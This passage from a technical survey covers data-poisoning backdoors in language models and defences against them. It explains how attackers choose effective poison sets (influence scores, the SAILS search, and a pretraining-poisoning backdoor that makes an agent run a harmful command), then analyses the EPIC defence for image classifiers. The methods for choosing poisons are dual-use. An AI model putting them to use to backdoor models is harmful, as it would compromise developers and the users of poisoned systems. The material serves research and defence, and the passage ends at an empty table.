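A cheaper approach is to estimate each candidate's *influence*, meaning how much the attack would gain if that candidate were in the training data, and take the candidates with the highest scores. The simplest estimate uses gradients. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the loss on some triggered prompts with the attacker's response, and $g_i$ the example gradient of candidate $i$. The score is

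$$s_i = \bar g^{\top} g_i$$

As in Gradient Matching, a high score means that training on the candidate should also lower the attacker's loss. TRAK, a popular refinement, instead computes $\bar g^{\top}F^{-1}g_i$, where the matrix $F$ summarises the gradients of the clean examples. This gives less weight to directions in which those gradients are large. With either method, a set's score is the sum of its members' scores.

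Such a score can be wrong even for a single example, because it is computed from the model at one moment, while fine-tuning keeps changing the model. Muhamed and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the model with each candidate as the only poison and comparing the true ranking with TRAK's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for one backdoor, 0.23 for another and −0.17 for the third. TRAK never ranked the best candidate first. For the three backdoors, 25, 19 and 3 of its top 100 candidates were in the true top 100, compared with about 12 expected from choosing 100 candidates at random.

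They also calculated TRAK scores on ten different models and tested each resulting set on all ten. A model's own scores never produced the best set for that model on any of the three backdoors. If the source of the scores made no difference, a model's own scores would have come first in about three of the 30 comparisons.

### When effects do not add up

Even perfect scores for single examples would leave another error, because poisons can strengthen or weaken one another. For an attack with poison set $S$, the success rate $R(S)$ is

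$$R(S) = r_0 + \sum_{i\in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $r_0$ is the success rate without any poisons, $a_i$ is what candidate $i$ adds alone, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having both $i$ and $j$. The remaining terms cover groups of three or more. Adding up individual scores ignores every term after the $a_i$. Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative and complementary if it is positive.

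Suppose an attacker can use two of four candidate poisons. Alone, A would give a success rate of 20%, B 18%, C 10% and D 8%. A and B are nearly the same prompt, so the model learns little from the second one, and $b_{AB}$ is −16 percentage points. C and D are about unrelated subjects, so the model learns from the pair to react to the trigger regardless of subject, and $b_{CD}$ is +30 percentage points. The other pairs don't interact.

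| Pair | Sum of individual effects | Interaction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 38 | −16 | 22% |
| A and C | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| C and D | 18 | +30 | 48% |

An attacker who ranks the candidates by their individual effects picks A and B, the least effective of these three pairs. More accurate scores wouldn't help, since the individual effects are already exact. Larger sets leave more room for this mistake, because nine poisons have nine individual effects but form 36 pairs. Muhamed and colleagues prove that the shortfall has no upper limit in the abstract problem. With real success rates, it can't exceed 100 percentage points.

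To look for interactions between poisons in a real model, the researchers built a poison set for one backdoor by repeatedly trying every remaining candidate and adding the one that helped most. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. This jump alone doesn't prove that the examples interact. A model produces the attacker's response only once that response becomes more likely than the alternatives, so the success rate can stay at zero and then jump even if the poisons' effects on the loss simply add up. In larger tests, with poisons chosen by gradient similarity, the success rate for all three backdoors stayed at 0% with up to four poisons and then rose sharply. The researchers call this direct evidence of interactions, but that claim is too strong for the same reason.

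Two further results are harder to explain that way. An attack using four copies of the best single candidate never succeeded, and one using the four individually best candidates succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the greedy set. If success depended only on the sum of individual effects, four copies of the strongest candidate would be the strongest possible set, whatever the threshold. The greedy set's four prompts were about astronomy, literature, proverbs and current events, so redundancy in the other two sets is a plausible reason for the difference.

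Both results come from one backdoor and one training procedure, but they show that a text poison's effectiveness can depend on the other poisons in its set.

### Higher scores, weaker attacks

Giving an attacker more candidate poisons to choose from can lead to a worse choice. Muhamed and colleagues tested the effect of pool size on SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, with two poisons per set. They enlarged the pool from 900 prompts to 50,000 and, at each size, tested the ten sets with the highest TRAK scores. The scores rose, but the success rate of the best of the ten sets fell from 36% to 16%. The larger pool contained all of the smaller one, so the better sets were still available, but they were no longer among the ten with the highest scores.

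This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Each score is a candidate's true effect plus an error. A pool of 50,000 candidates contains many more with large errors in their favour than a smaller pool does, and these take up many of the top ranks. A larger pool probably also contains more near-copies of any high-scoring prompt.

Penalising similarity between the chosen examples made one LLaMA backdoor much more effective. Sets chosen purely by TRAK score succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, while random sets averaged 20%. The best of many combinations of penalty and pool size reached 76%. The best combination differed between backdoors, and the same search reached only 49% on a second one.

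### Scoring whole sets

The researchers' own method, SAILS, predicts the strength of a whole set of poisons. The attacker first fine-tunes the model on each of about 500 random poison sets and measures the loss on triggered prompts. A small language model learns to predict that loss from the text of all the prompts in a set, so it can account for prompts that duplicate or complement each other. The attacker uses this predictor to score 500,000 new sets, fine-tunes on ten of them (mostly those with the best predictions, plus a few at random), adds the results to the predictor's training data and repeats the process. Finally, the attacker keeps the set with the best measured result.

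The predictor only has to get one strong set into the shortlist, because testing then decides between the shortlisted sets and eliminates any that the predictor overrated. It predicts the loss because success rates barely distinguish weak sets from each other. For one backdoor, 82% of random sets had a success rate of exactly zero.

In the fairest comparison, each method could fine-tune and test the model 1,500 times for each backdoor. SAILS reached an average success rate of 77%. The strongest influence method tested its 1,500 highest-scoring sets and reached 56%, the same as testing 1,500 random sets and keeping the best. Influence scores did better than random search on one backdoor and worse on the other two. A single random set, which is what is usually tested, succeeded 24% of the time on average, so the usual test would have shown less than a third of the success rate that a determined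 attacker could reach.

The paper's main reported gain, 30 percentage points, is over influence methods limited to ten tests. When every method gets the same number of tests, the gain is 21 points. The 77% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried more than one way of searching with the predictor and reported the best result for each backdoor.

The search is not very expensive. For one backdoor, it takes about 76 hours on a single high-end processor, at an estimated cost of $75 to $150. A predictor trained on the runs from this search also worked when fine-tuning was longer and used more clean data and more poisons. In that setting it averaged 69%, compared with 52% for a random search that used the same amount of computation.

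### Small sets and repeatable training

The poison sets in the main comparison contained only two to five poisons, and those in the longer runs contained five to nine. For each backdoor, the researchers used the smallest number of poisons that had any real success. The choice of poisons probably matters most at that number, since almost nothing works with fewer poisons and most sets might work with many more. The range from 3% to 80% therefore probably doesn't hold at every poison budget.

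The researchers also used all the examples in every training step, so that the same poison set always gave the same result. Developers normally use mini-batches, which are small groups of examples in random order. When the researchers retested their sets with batches of 32 and five random orders, the SAILS sets still did better on average than the influence sets on every backdoor, but results varied considerably from one order to another.

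Doubling the clean data stopped every attack completely when each step used all the examples, but with mini-batches some individual runs still reached up to 71%. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of mini-batches, but much of it may come from the total weight each poison receives during training. With four poisons, 200 clean examples and 50 passes through the data, averaging over all 204 examples gives each poison a weight of 1/204 in each of 50 steps, for a total of 0.25. With 400 clean examples, the total falls to 0.12. In batches of 32, each poison appears once per pass with a weight of 1/32, for a total of 1.56. Extra clean data doesn't change that total, because it adds more steps without reducing the poison's weight in its own steps. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the pull of the clean examples and the way modern optimisers rescale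 each step.

Sets chosen for one model did not consistently beat random sets on other models. The researchers tested ten SAILS sets and ten random sets for each backdoor on nine other models. The best SAILS set had a lower attack loss than the best random set in 16 of 27 comparisons, some by less than 0.01. If the two groups were equally good, SAILS would be expected to win 13 or 14. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will fine-tune therefore gains much less from choosing poisons carefully.

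### How many poisons a large model needs

Researchers working with larger training sets have mostly studied how many poisons an attack needs, and less often which ones. Until recently they stated that number as a share of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), even 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, which is more than most attackers could hope to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to whether an attack works. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250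 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with mini-batch training, where extra clean data doesn't shrink the training steps that a poison causes. As in the toy example of the frogs and airplanes, the clean data also do little to counteract the poisons, since clean text rarely contains the trigger. However, further training on clean data did slowly weaken one of the backdoors.

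*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern from 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisons produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when 750 poisons would have made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisons. Clean data still helped the attacker, because when there were at least as many clean examples as poisons, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated on prompts without the trigger.

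Poison counts from different studies are hard to compare. In the main tests of *Pick Your Poison*, the model trained on each poison 50 or 100 times, whereas in the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues it trained on each one once. The backdoors and the standards for success also differ, so a handful of poisons in one study and 750 in another don't contradict each other.

Larger models often need fewer poisons. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a model with three billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million when each was trained with 100 poisons. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor became reliable at 23 poisons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 or fewer in a seven-billion one. Just below the threshold, results varied widely from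 run to run. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were more vulnerable on average, but that larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 were probably less vulnerable than smaller ones.

The share of poisoned text does matter when poisoning degrades a model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The degradation grew roughly as a power of $\varepsilon$, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. The corrupted text has no rare trigger for the model to learn separately, and training on it works against training on the clean text, because both affect the same predictions.

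### Which poisons the counts assume

Souly and colleagues got the figure of 250 with poisons they had not selected for strength. They made each document from the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens, and distributed the documents uniformly at random through the training data. So 250 unselected poisons are enough for that backdoor, but an attacker who chose documents for their strength might succeed with 100.

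The content of poisoned documents can matter a great deal in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that runs commands on a computer, carry out a harmful command when it saw a trigger. They compared documents that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose with documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations. Each kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, and the models were then trained further on clean data. Models poisoned with the prose documents produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for those poisoned with the conversations. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The researchers suggest that the later clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than a belief about what the trigger means.

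That comparison is between two poison designs, with documents of each kind generated at random, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker could gain by selecting documents within one design. It does show that the figure of 250 documents doesn't hold in every setting. With 2,500 prose documents and a different trigger, the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, and with about 50,000 it did so for 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate with more documents to chance.

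Large random sets of poisons should differ less from one another than small ones. If poisons acted independently, the average strength of a random set would vary about eight times less with 250 members than with four, because the variation shrinks with the square root of the set's size. It would then matter little which poisons happened to be drawn, but deliberate choice could still matter a lot, since an attacker can generate thousands of documents and keep the 250 that work best together. Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining, which they name as a natural next step. Until someone does, a model or defence that withstands a given number of random poisons cannot be assumed to withstand the same number of chosen ones.

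## How does training on a subset remove damaging poisons?

If a small part of a poison set does most of the damage, a defender doesn't have to find every poison. EPIC (Effective Poison Identification; Yang and colleagues, 2022) is a defence for image classifiers based on this idea. It trains the network as usual, but every few epochs it drops pictures whose gradients don't resemble those of any other picture in their class, then continues with the rest. The defender doesn't need to know the kind of attack or have a network already trained on clean data.

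### The procedure

EPIC starts with a warm-up of $K$ epochs on all the data, including the poisons. It then repeats the following steps every $T$ epochs until training ends:

1. For every picture still in the training set, compute the gradient of the loss at the network's last layer.
2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids to represent the gradients of the whole class.
3. Assign every picture to the medoid in its class with the most similar gradient.
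4. Drop each medoid that represents only itself.
5. Train on the remaining pictures for $T$ epochs.

EPIC can drop only medoids, so the number of medoids limits how many pictures it can remove in one round. A picture that isn't a medoid belongs to some medoid's group, and EPIC keeps both that picture and its medoid until the next round. A dropped picture never returns, even if it was clean.

The method compares examples only within a class because an effective poison can be detected by its movement away from its own class. Comparisons across classes would also be less reliable, since the usual shortcut for estimating the distance between two gradients holds only for examples with the same label.

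### Choosing the medoids

Let $V_c$ be the pictures in class $c$, $g_i$ the gradient of picture $i$, $S$ the set of medoids and $k_c$ the number of medoids allowed. The ideal choice solves the *k-medoids* problem:

$$S^* \in \arg\min_{S\subseteq V_c,\ |S|\le k_c}\ \sum_{i\in V_c}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|g_i-g_j\|$$

The inner minimum is the distance from picture $i$ to its nearest medoid, and the sum adds these distances over the class. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 pictures, and there are about $10^{704}$ ways to choose 500 of them. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

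Yang and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a *facility location* problem, named after the task of placing a limited number of warehouses so that every customer is near one. The quantity to maximise is

$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in V_c}\ \max_{j\in S}\ \big(c_0-\|g_i-g_j\|\big)$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant at least as large as the greatest distance between any two gradients, and $F$ is zero for the empty set. With $n$ pictures, $F(S)$ equals $nc_0$ minus the total distance in the k-medoids problem, so maximising $F$ minimises that distance.

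$F$ has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding a medoid to a small set raises $F$ at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. A simple greedy algorithm therefore works well. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the picture that raises $F$ most, until it has $k_c$ medoids.

To see why, compare the greedy set at any stage with the best possible set. Adding all $k_c$ members of the best set would close the gap between the two values of $F$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those members would close $1/k_c$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy algorithm adds a picture at least as good. After $k_c$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/k_c)^{k_c}$ of the best value, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%. Therefore

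$$F(S_{\text{greedy}})\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)F(S^*)$$

The greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value of $F$ when the number of medoids is fixed in advance, as in EPIC's algorithm. The paper's formula instead describes finding the smallest set, without giving the value of $F$ it must reach, and that version has a different guarantee.

The 63% guarantee is also weaker for distances than for $F$. Substituting $F = nc_0 - \text{total distance}$ shows that, in the worst case, the average distance to the nearest medoid could be $0.37c_0$ plus 63% of the best possible average. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the medoids represent the class well, not that the lone medoids are poisons.

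A plain greedy search needs a number of operations proportional to $nk_c$. Versions that examine random samples of the candidates reduce this to roughly $n$.

### Ten gradients and three medoids

Suppose a class has ten pictures and each gradient has two entries. Six clean pictures have gradients near (1, 0), three have gradients near (0, 1), and one poison has the gradient (−1, −1). The differences within each clean group are small enough to ignore. The two clean groups are 1.41 apart, and the poison is 2.24 from each, so $c_0 = 2.24$ is large enough.

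EPIC chooses three medoids. The table shows how much each possible choice would raise $F$ at each step:

| Step | A picture near (1, 0) | A picture near (0, 1) | The poison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.88 | 11.64 | 2.24 | near (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 4.24 | 2.24 | near (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 | the poison |

The first medoid comes from the largest group. At the second step, choosing a medoid near (0, 1) reduces the distance to the nearest medoid by 1.41 for each of three pictures, or about 4.2 in total, while choosing the poison would reduce only its own distance, by 2.24. Once both clean groups have a medoid, the poison is the only picture still far from one, so it becomes the third. The three medoids represent six, three and one pictures respectively, and EPIC drops the poison because it represents only itself.

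If a second poison lies at almost the same point as the first, making either one a medoid would reduce the total distance by 2.24 for each poison, or 4.47 altogether. A medoid near (0, 1) would reduce it by only 4.24, so a poison becomes the second medoid and the smaller clean group gets the third. The groups then have six, three and two members. No medoid is alone in its group, so both poisons survive. A few effective poisons can therefore escape this rule if they lie close together in gradient space, whether by chance or by the attacker's design.

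The number of medoids also affects which pictures EPIC drops. With only two medoids for the original ten pictures, both would come from the clean groups. The poison would join one of these groups despite its distance of 2.24, and EPIC would keep it. With four medoids, the fourth would have to come from a clean group, where it might represent only itself. EPIC would then drop that clean picture along with the poison.

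In the version with two poisons, a fourth medoid could separate them, but only if that reduced the total distance more than splitting a clean group would. EPIC counts a picture as isolated whenever no other picture shares its medoid, no matter how far away the others are, so it can drop pictures even from a completely clean dataset.

### Why ten numbers per picture may be enough

Full example gradients are expensive, because each one requires a backward pass through the network. EPIC instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the ten scores that the network turns into probabilities. For the usual classification loss, this is simply

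$$p_i-y_i$$

where $p_i$ lists the ten predicted probabilities and $y_i$ has a 1 for the picture's label and 0 for every other class. The network already produces these probabilities when it classifies the picture, so EPIC needs no backward pass. Within a class, these gradients differ only in the predicted probabilities, and the distance between two of them can never exceed $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which can serve as $c_0$. (The gradients in the example above are simplified and don't obey this limit.)

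In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) give the argument for ignoring the other layers. They wanted to speed up training by concentrating on the pictures that change the network most. For a simple network, they write the gradient for any layer's weights as a product of three parts: the numbers entering that layer, the effect of the layers after it, and the gradient at the output. The gradient's length is at most the product of the lengths of these parts. Common methods of setting the initial weights and normalising the numbers inside a network keep the first two parts similar across pictures, so most of the variation in gradient length comes from the gradient at the output.

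This argument is about the length of one gradient, whereas EPIC needs the distance between two. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, extended it to distances. For two pictures with full gradients $G_i$ and $G_j$, their approximate bound is

$$\|G_i-G_j\|\ \le\ c_1\,\big\|(p_i-y_i)-(p_j-y_j)\big\|+c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Yang and colleagues write the bound without $c_2$, but that constant matters. Even if two pictures in the same class have exactly the same predicted probabilities, their full gradients can differ by up to $c_2$.

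The toy classifier of frogs and airplanes has only one score, so the output gradient of a frog is the single number $p-1$. At the start of training, it is −0.12 for the ordinary frogs and −0.73 for the retouched one, which would therefore stand out. But a frog with features (2, 5), if an attacker could make one, would have the same score as an ordinary frog under the starting weights (1, 0), and so the same output gradient of −0.12. EPIC would treat the two alike, even though their full gradients are quite different because the new frog pushes on the second weight, which the ordinary frogs don't affect.

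The ten numbers are therefore enough only if effective poisons also have unusual predicted probabilities at some point during training. Most of the effective poisons that Yang and colleagues tested did, but the bound doesn't guarantee this for other attacks.

### Medoid share, warm-up and drop interval

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC with medoids making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and used a longer warm-up for larger shares. In training from scratch, they ran the selection every 2 epochs in 40-epoch runs and every 10 epochs in 200-epoch runs. For CIFAR-10 this works out as follows:

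| Medoid share | Medoids per class | Average group size at first | Warm-up | Rounds in 40 epochs | Rounds in 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 10 | 10 epochs | 15 | 19 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 5 | 20 epochs | 10 | 18 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 3.3 | 30 epochs | 5 | 17 |

A larger share of medoids makes the groups smaller. A poison is then less likely to be grouped with clean pictures, but more clean pictures also end up alone. The algorithm as written keeps the number of medoids fixed while the dataset shrinks, so the average group would shrink further. If a class went from 5,000 pictures to 4,000, 500 medoids would represent eight pictures each on average instead of ten.

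The warm-up protects clean pictures. Early in training, the network hasn't yet learned what pictures in a class have in common, so gradients are spread out more evenly and many clean pictures would look isolated. More medoids make this problem worse, which is a plausible reason for the longer warm-up.

But a long warm-up also gives the attack time to work. *Coresets for Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2022), an unfinished draft with placeholders instead of authors' names, reports unprotected 40-epoch runs on two datasets poisoned with Gradient Matching. The networks began to misclassify the target at epochs 15 and 21. With a 30-epoch warm-up, a network could therefore be poisoned before EPIC dropped its first picture.

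The last ten epochs would then have to undo the damage as well as prevent more, and do so with small steps, because the schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 25 and 35. EPIC still worked in this setting, so either the damage was reversible or few of the tested networks had suffered it by then.

The drop interval $T$ determines how closely the selection follows the changing gradients. A poison that sits among clean pictures in one round can be isolated in the next, so repeated rounds can catch poisons that one round would miss. However, each round can also drop clean pictures that have become isolated, and removing one picture can leave a neighbour isolated. In transfer learning, where the poisons separate from their class within the first two epochs, Yang and colleagues ran the selection after every epoch.

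### What the theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues also prove a result about how dropping examples affects training. Theorem 3.1 assumes that the loss satisfies the *PL\* condition* on the region $\Theta$ of parameter values that training passes through:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)\qquad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Under this condition, the loss is steep wherever it is high, so gradient descent cannot get stuck where the loss is above zero. The constant $\mu$ sets how steep it must be. *Fit without fear* (2021), an overview of the mathematics of deep learning, traces the idea to Polyak's 1963 work. PL stands for Polyak and Łojasiewicz.

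If the condition holds and training uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the theorem gives the following bound, with its last term rearranged here to make the sign clearer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\ \le\ (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\;+\;\frac{2\rho\nabla_{\max}-\rho^2}{2\mu}$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss on the full dataset, including the poisons and everything EPIC has dropped.
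- $\theta_0$ is the set of parameters at the start, and $\theta_t$ the set after $t$ steps of training on the remaining examples.
- $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mu$ is the constant from the PL\* condition.
- $\rho$ is the largest change in the length of the gradient caused by dropping examples.
- $\nabla_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the length of the full gradient.

The first term is the usual bound for training on all the data, and it shrinks by the same factor at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the factor is 0.95, so after 100 steps the term is 0.6% of the starting loss. The second term comes from dropping examples. It doesn't shrink with more training, and it is zero if EPIC drops nothing.

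Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the PL\* condition around their random starting point. They also show that if the condition holds over a large enough region, that region contains parameters with zero loss, and gradient descent quickly converges to such a point. They expect the condition to hold for most parameter values when a model has more parameters than outputs to fit. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 500,000 outputs to fit (ten for each of 50,000 training pictures), so the assumption is plausible. Yang and colleagues don't prove it for their networks, but they argue that it probably holds after the warm-up, when the loss behaves more regularly.

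Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't bound the attack's success. The formula doesn't include the target, and two networks with the same training loss can classify the target differently. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ also includes the poisons, so the theorem compares EPIC with ordinary training on poisoned data, which is what the attacker wants. If EPIC dropped no examples, $\rho$ would be zero and the bound would be at its tightest, but the attack would work at full strength.

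In the toy example, the push from the retouched frog has a length of 2.31, compared with 2.74 for all the pictures together. Dropping that frog would save the target, but it would also change the gradient a lot and make the bound loose. In a large dataset, dropping a few poisons usually changes the total much less. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient of the pictures EPIC kept was closer to the full gradient than the gradients of random subsets of the same size were. This suggests that $\rho$ is fairly small and that the network can still learn the clean pictures. But the theorem covers only training loss, so it gives no direct guarantee of accuracy on new pictures.

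### A gap in the proof

Let $g_t$ be the full gradient at step $t$ and $g_t^S$ the gradient on the examples that EPIC kept. The published proof starts its analysis of EPIC with

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\ \le\ -\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|g_t^S\|^2$$

With small enough steps, this would be true if $\mathcal{L}$ were the loss on the kept examples. But $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the full dataset, and a step that lowers the loss on the kept examples can raise it. Suppose a model has one parameter and the full gradient is +1, made up of +2 from the dropped examples and −1 from the kept ones. The gradient has length 1 both before and after dropping, so $\rho$ is 0 by the theorem's definition. Yet training on the kept examples moves the parameter in the direction that increases the full loss.

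The standard argument for gradient descent avoids this problem by measuring the difference between the two gradients as vectors. It requires the full loss to be $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the parameters move. A step along the kept examples' gradient then gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\eta\,g_t^{\top}g_t^S+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g_t^S\|^2$$

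The middle term takes account of direction. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, it becomes positive and the loss may rise. Now let $\rho$ be an upper limit on $\|g_t^S-g_t\|$. The identity

$$2\,g_t^{\top}g_t^S=\|g_t\|^2+\|g_t^S\|^2-\|g_t^S-g_t\|^2$$

replaces the product of the gradients with their lengths and the error. If the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, the terms containing $\|g_t^S\|^2$ add up to zero or less and can be left out. This leaves

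$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\rho^2\ \le\ (1-\eta\mu)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)+\frac{\eta}{2}\rho^2$$

where the second inequality uses the PL\* condition. Every step adds at most $\eta\rho^2/2$ to the bound, and later steps shrink what earlier ones added. Over any number of steps, the additions come to no more than $\eta\rho^2/2$ divided by $\eta\mu$:

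$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\ \le\ (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)+\frac{\rho^2}{2\mu}$$

The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds if $\rho$ measures the difference between the gradients, the step size is at most $1/\beta$, and $\rho$ is no larger than $\nabla_{\max}$. The corrected bound is tighter than the published one when $\rho$ is small. For example, with $\rho = 0.2$, $\nabla_{\max} = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the published residual term is 1.8 and the corrected one is 0.2.

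Both versions of the theorem apply to gradient descent on all the remaining data with a constant learning rate, whereas Yang and colleagues trained on mini-batches with a decreasing learning rate. So the theorem is best read as explaining why carefully dropping examples needn't harm training much, rather than as a guarantee for their experiments.

### From faster training to removing poisons

The idea of choosing medoids by their gradients predates EPIC, and its first purpose was speed. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec wanted a *coreset*, a small subset that gives nearly the same result as training on all the data. Their method, CRAIG, trains only on the medoids and gives each one a weight $\gamma_j$ equal to the number of examples in its group. The reason for using medoids is the inequality

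$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j g_j\Big\|\ \le\ \sum_{i\in V}\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

where $V$ is the whole dataset. The left side is the error in the total gradient from using only the weighted medoids, and the right side is the total distance that the k-medoids problem minimises. Their convergence proof also treats the gradient error explicitly, with a step size of at most $1/\beta$, though only for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum. CRAIG made training up to three times faster for neural networks.

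In *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020) then applied the idea to accidental labelling errors. They argue that correctly labelled examples have similar gradients and form groups, while mislabelled ones are scattered. Their method, CRUST, also trains on weighted medoids, but first blends each one with another example from its group. When 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were subject to random noise, CRUST reached 58.3% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the next best method.

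CRUST relies on scattered examples not becoming medoids, whereas EPIC relies on them becoming medoids that represent only themselves. Both can happen, depending on the number of medoids. In the example with ten gradients, the poison was not a medoid when there were two medoids but became one when there were three. In line with this, the share of correct labels among CRUST's medoids fell when the share of examples chosen as medoids rose from 30% to 70%. But CRUST normally chose 50%, more than EPIC's 10% to 30%, so the number of medoids doesn't fully explain the difference. CRUST also grouped examples by the class the network predicted rather than by their given labels, and it dealt with far more bad examples than the 1% in a typical poisoning test.

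The unfinished draft shows that a coreset designed for speed doesn't stop poisoning, because a good coreset reproduces the gradient of the full dataset, including the part that comes from the poisons. When training used a CRAIG coreset of half the data, three of six 200-epoch runs on one poisoned dataset still ended up poisoned. Removing medoids that the network confidently assigned to another class protected that dataset but failed on a second one, even with a stricter cut-off.

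*Coresets for Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks* then drops medoids that represent only themselves. With training on only the remaining medoids, the attack succeeded on just one of 20 poisoned datasets, but accuracy was only 81% to 82%. To raise accuracy, the draft proposes training on every picture in the larger groups, as EPIC does, instead of only on their medoids.

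## How well does dropping isolated examples work, and what does it cost?

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poison budget of 1%. Each poisoned dataset has its own target, or its own pair of classes for a backdoor, so each dataset counts as one trial.

| Attack | Layers the victim trains | Poisoned datasets | Attack success without → with EPIC | Accuracy without → with EPIC |
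|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | all, from scratch | 100 | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | all, from scratch | 20 | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last only | 100 | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | last only | 20 | 40% → 0% | 94.68% → 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope | all, from a pretrained network | 20 | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% |

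Training from scratch took 200 epochs and training the last layer took 40. The perturbation budget was 8/255, but Sleeper Agent used 16/255 and Feature Collision penalized large changes instead of setting a fixed limit.

EPIC stopped nearly all the targeted attacks. In training from scratch, it also raised the share of ordinary test pictures that the network misclassified from about 5% to 10%. The backdoor was harder to remove, and 11.55% of patched pictures still received the attacker's label. An attacker can use a backdoor repeatedly, and if each patched picture had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 71% of the time.

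The smaller trials leave room for a higher true success rate. If an attack really succeeds at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The two results of 0 out of 20 are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%, and the result of 1 out of 100 with a rate of up to 4.7%. The weakest evidence comes from TinyImageNet, where Yang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on ten datasets poisoned with Bullseye Polytope. The attack succeeded on four datasets without a defence and on none with EPIC, but zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Accuracy fell from 61.80% without a defence to 57.50% with EPIC.

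### What a larger medoid share buys

Yang and colleagues compared three medoid shares against Gradient Matching on the same 100 datasets, with running times on one graphics processor:

| Medoid share | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy | Time | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
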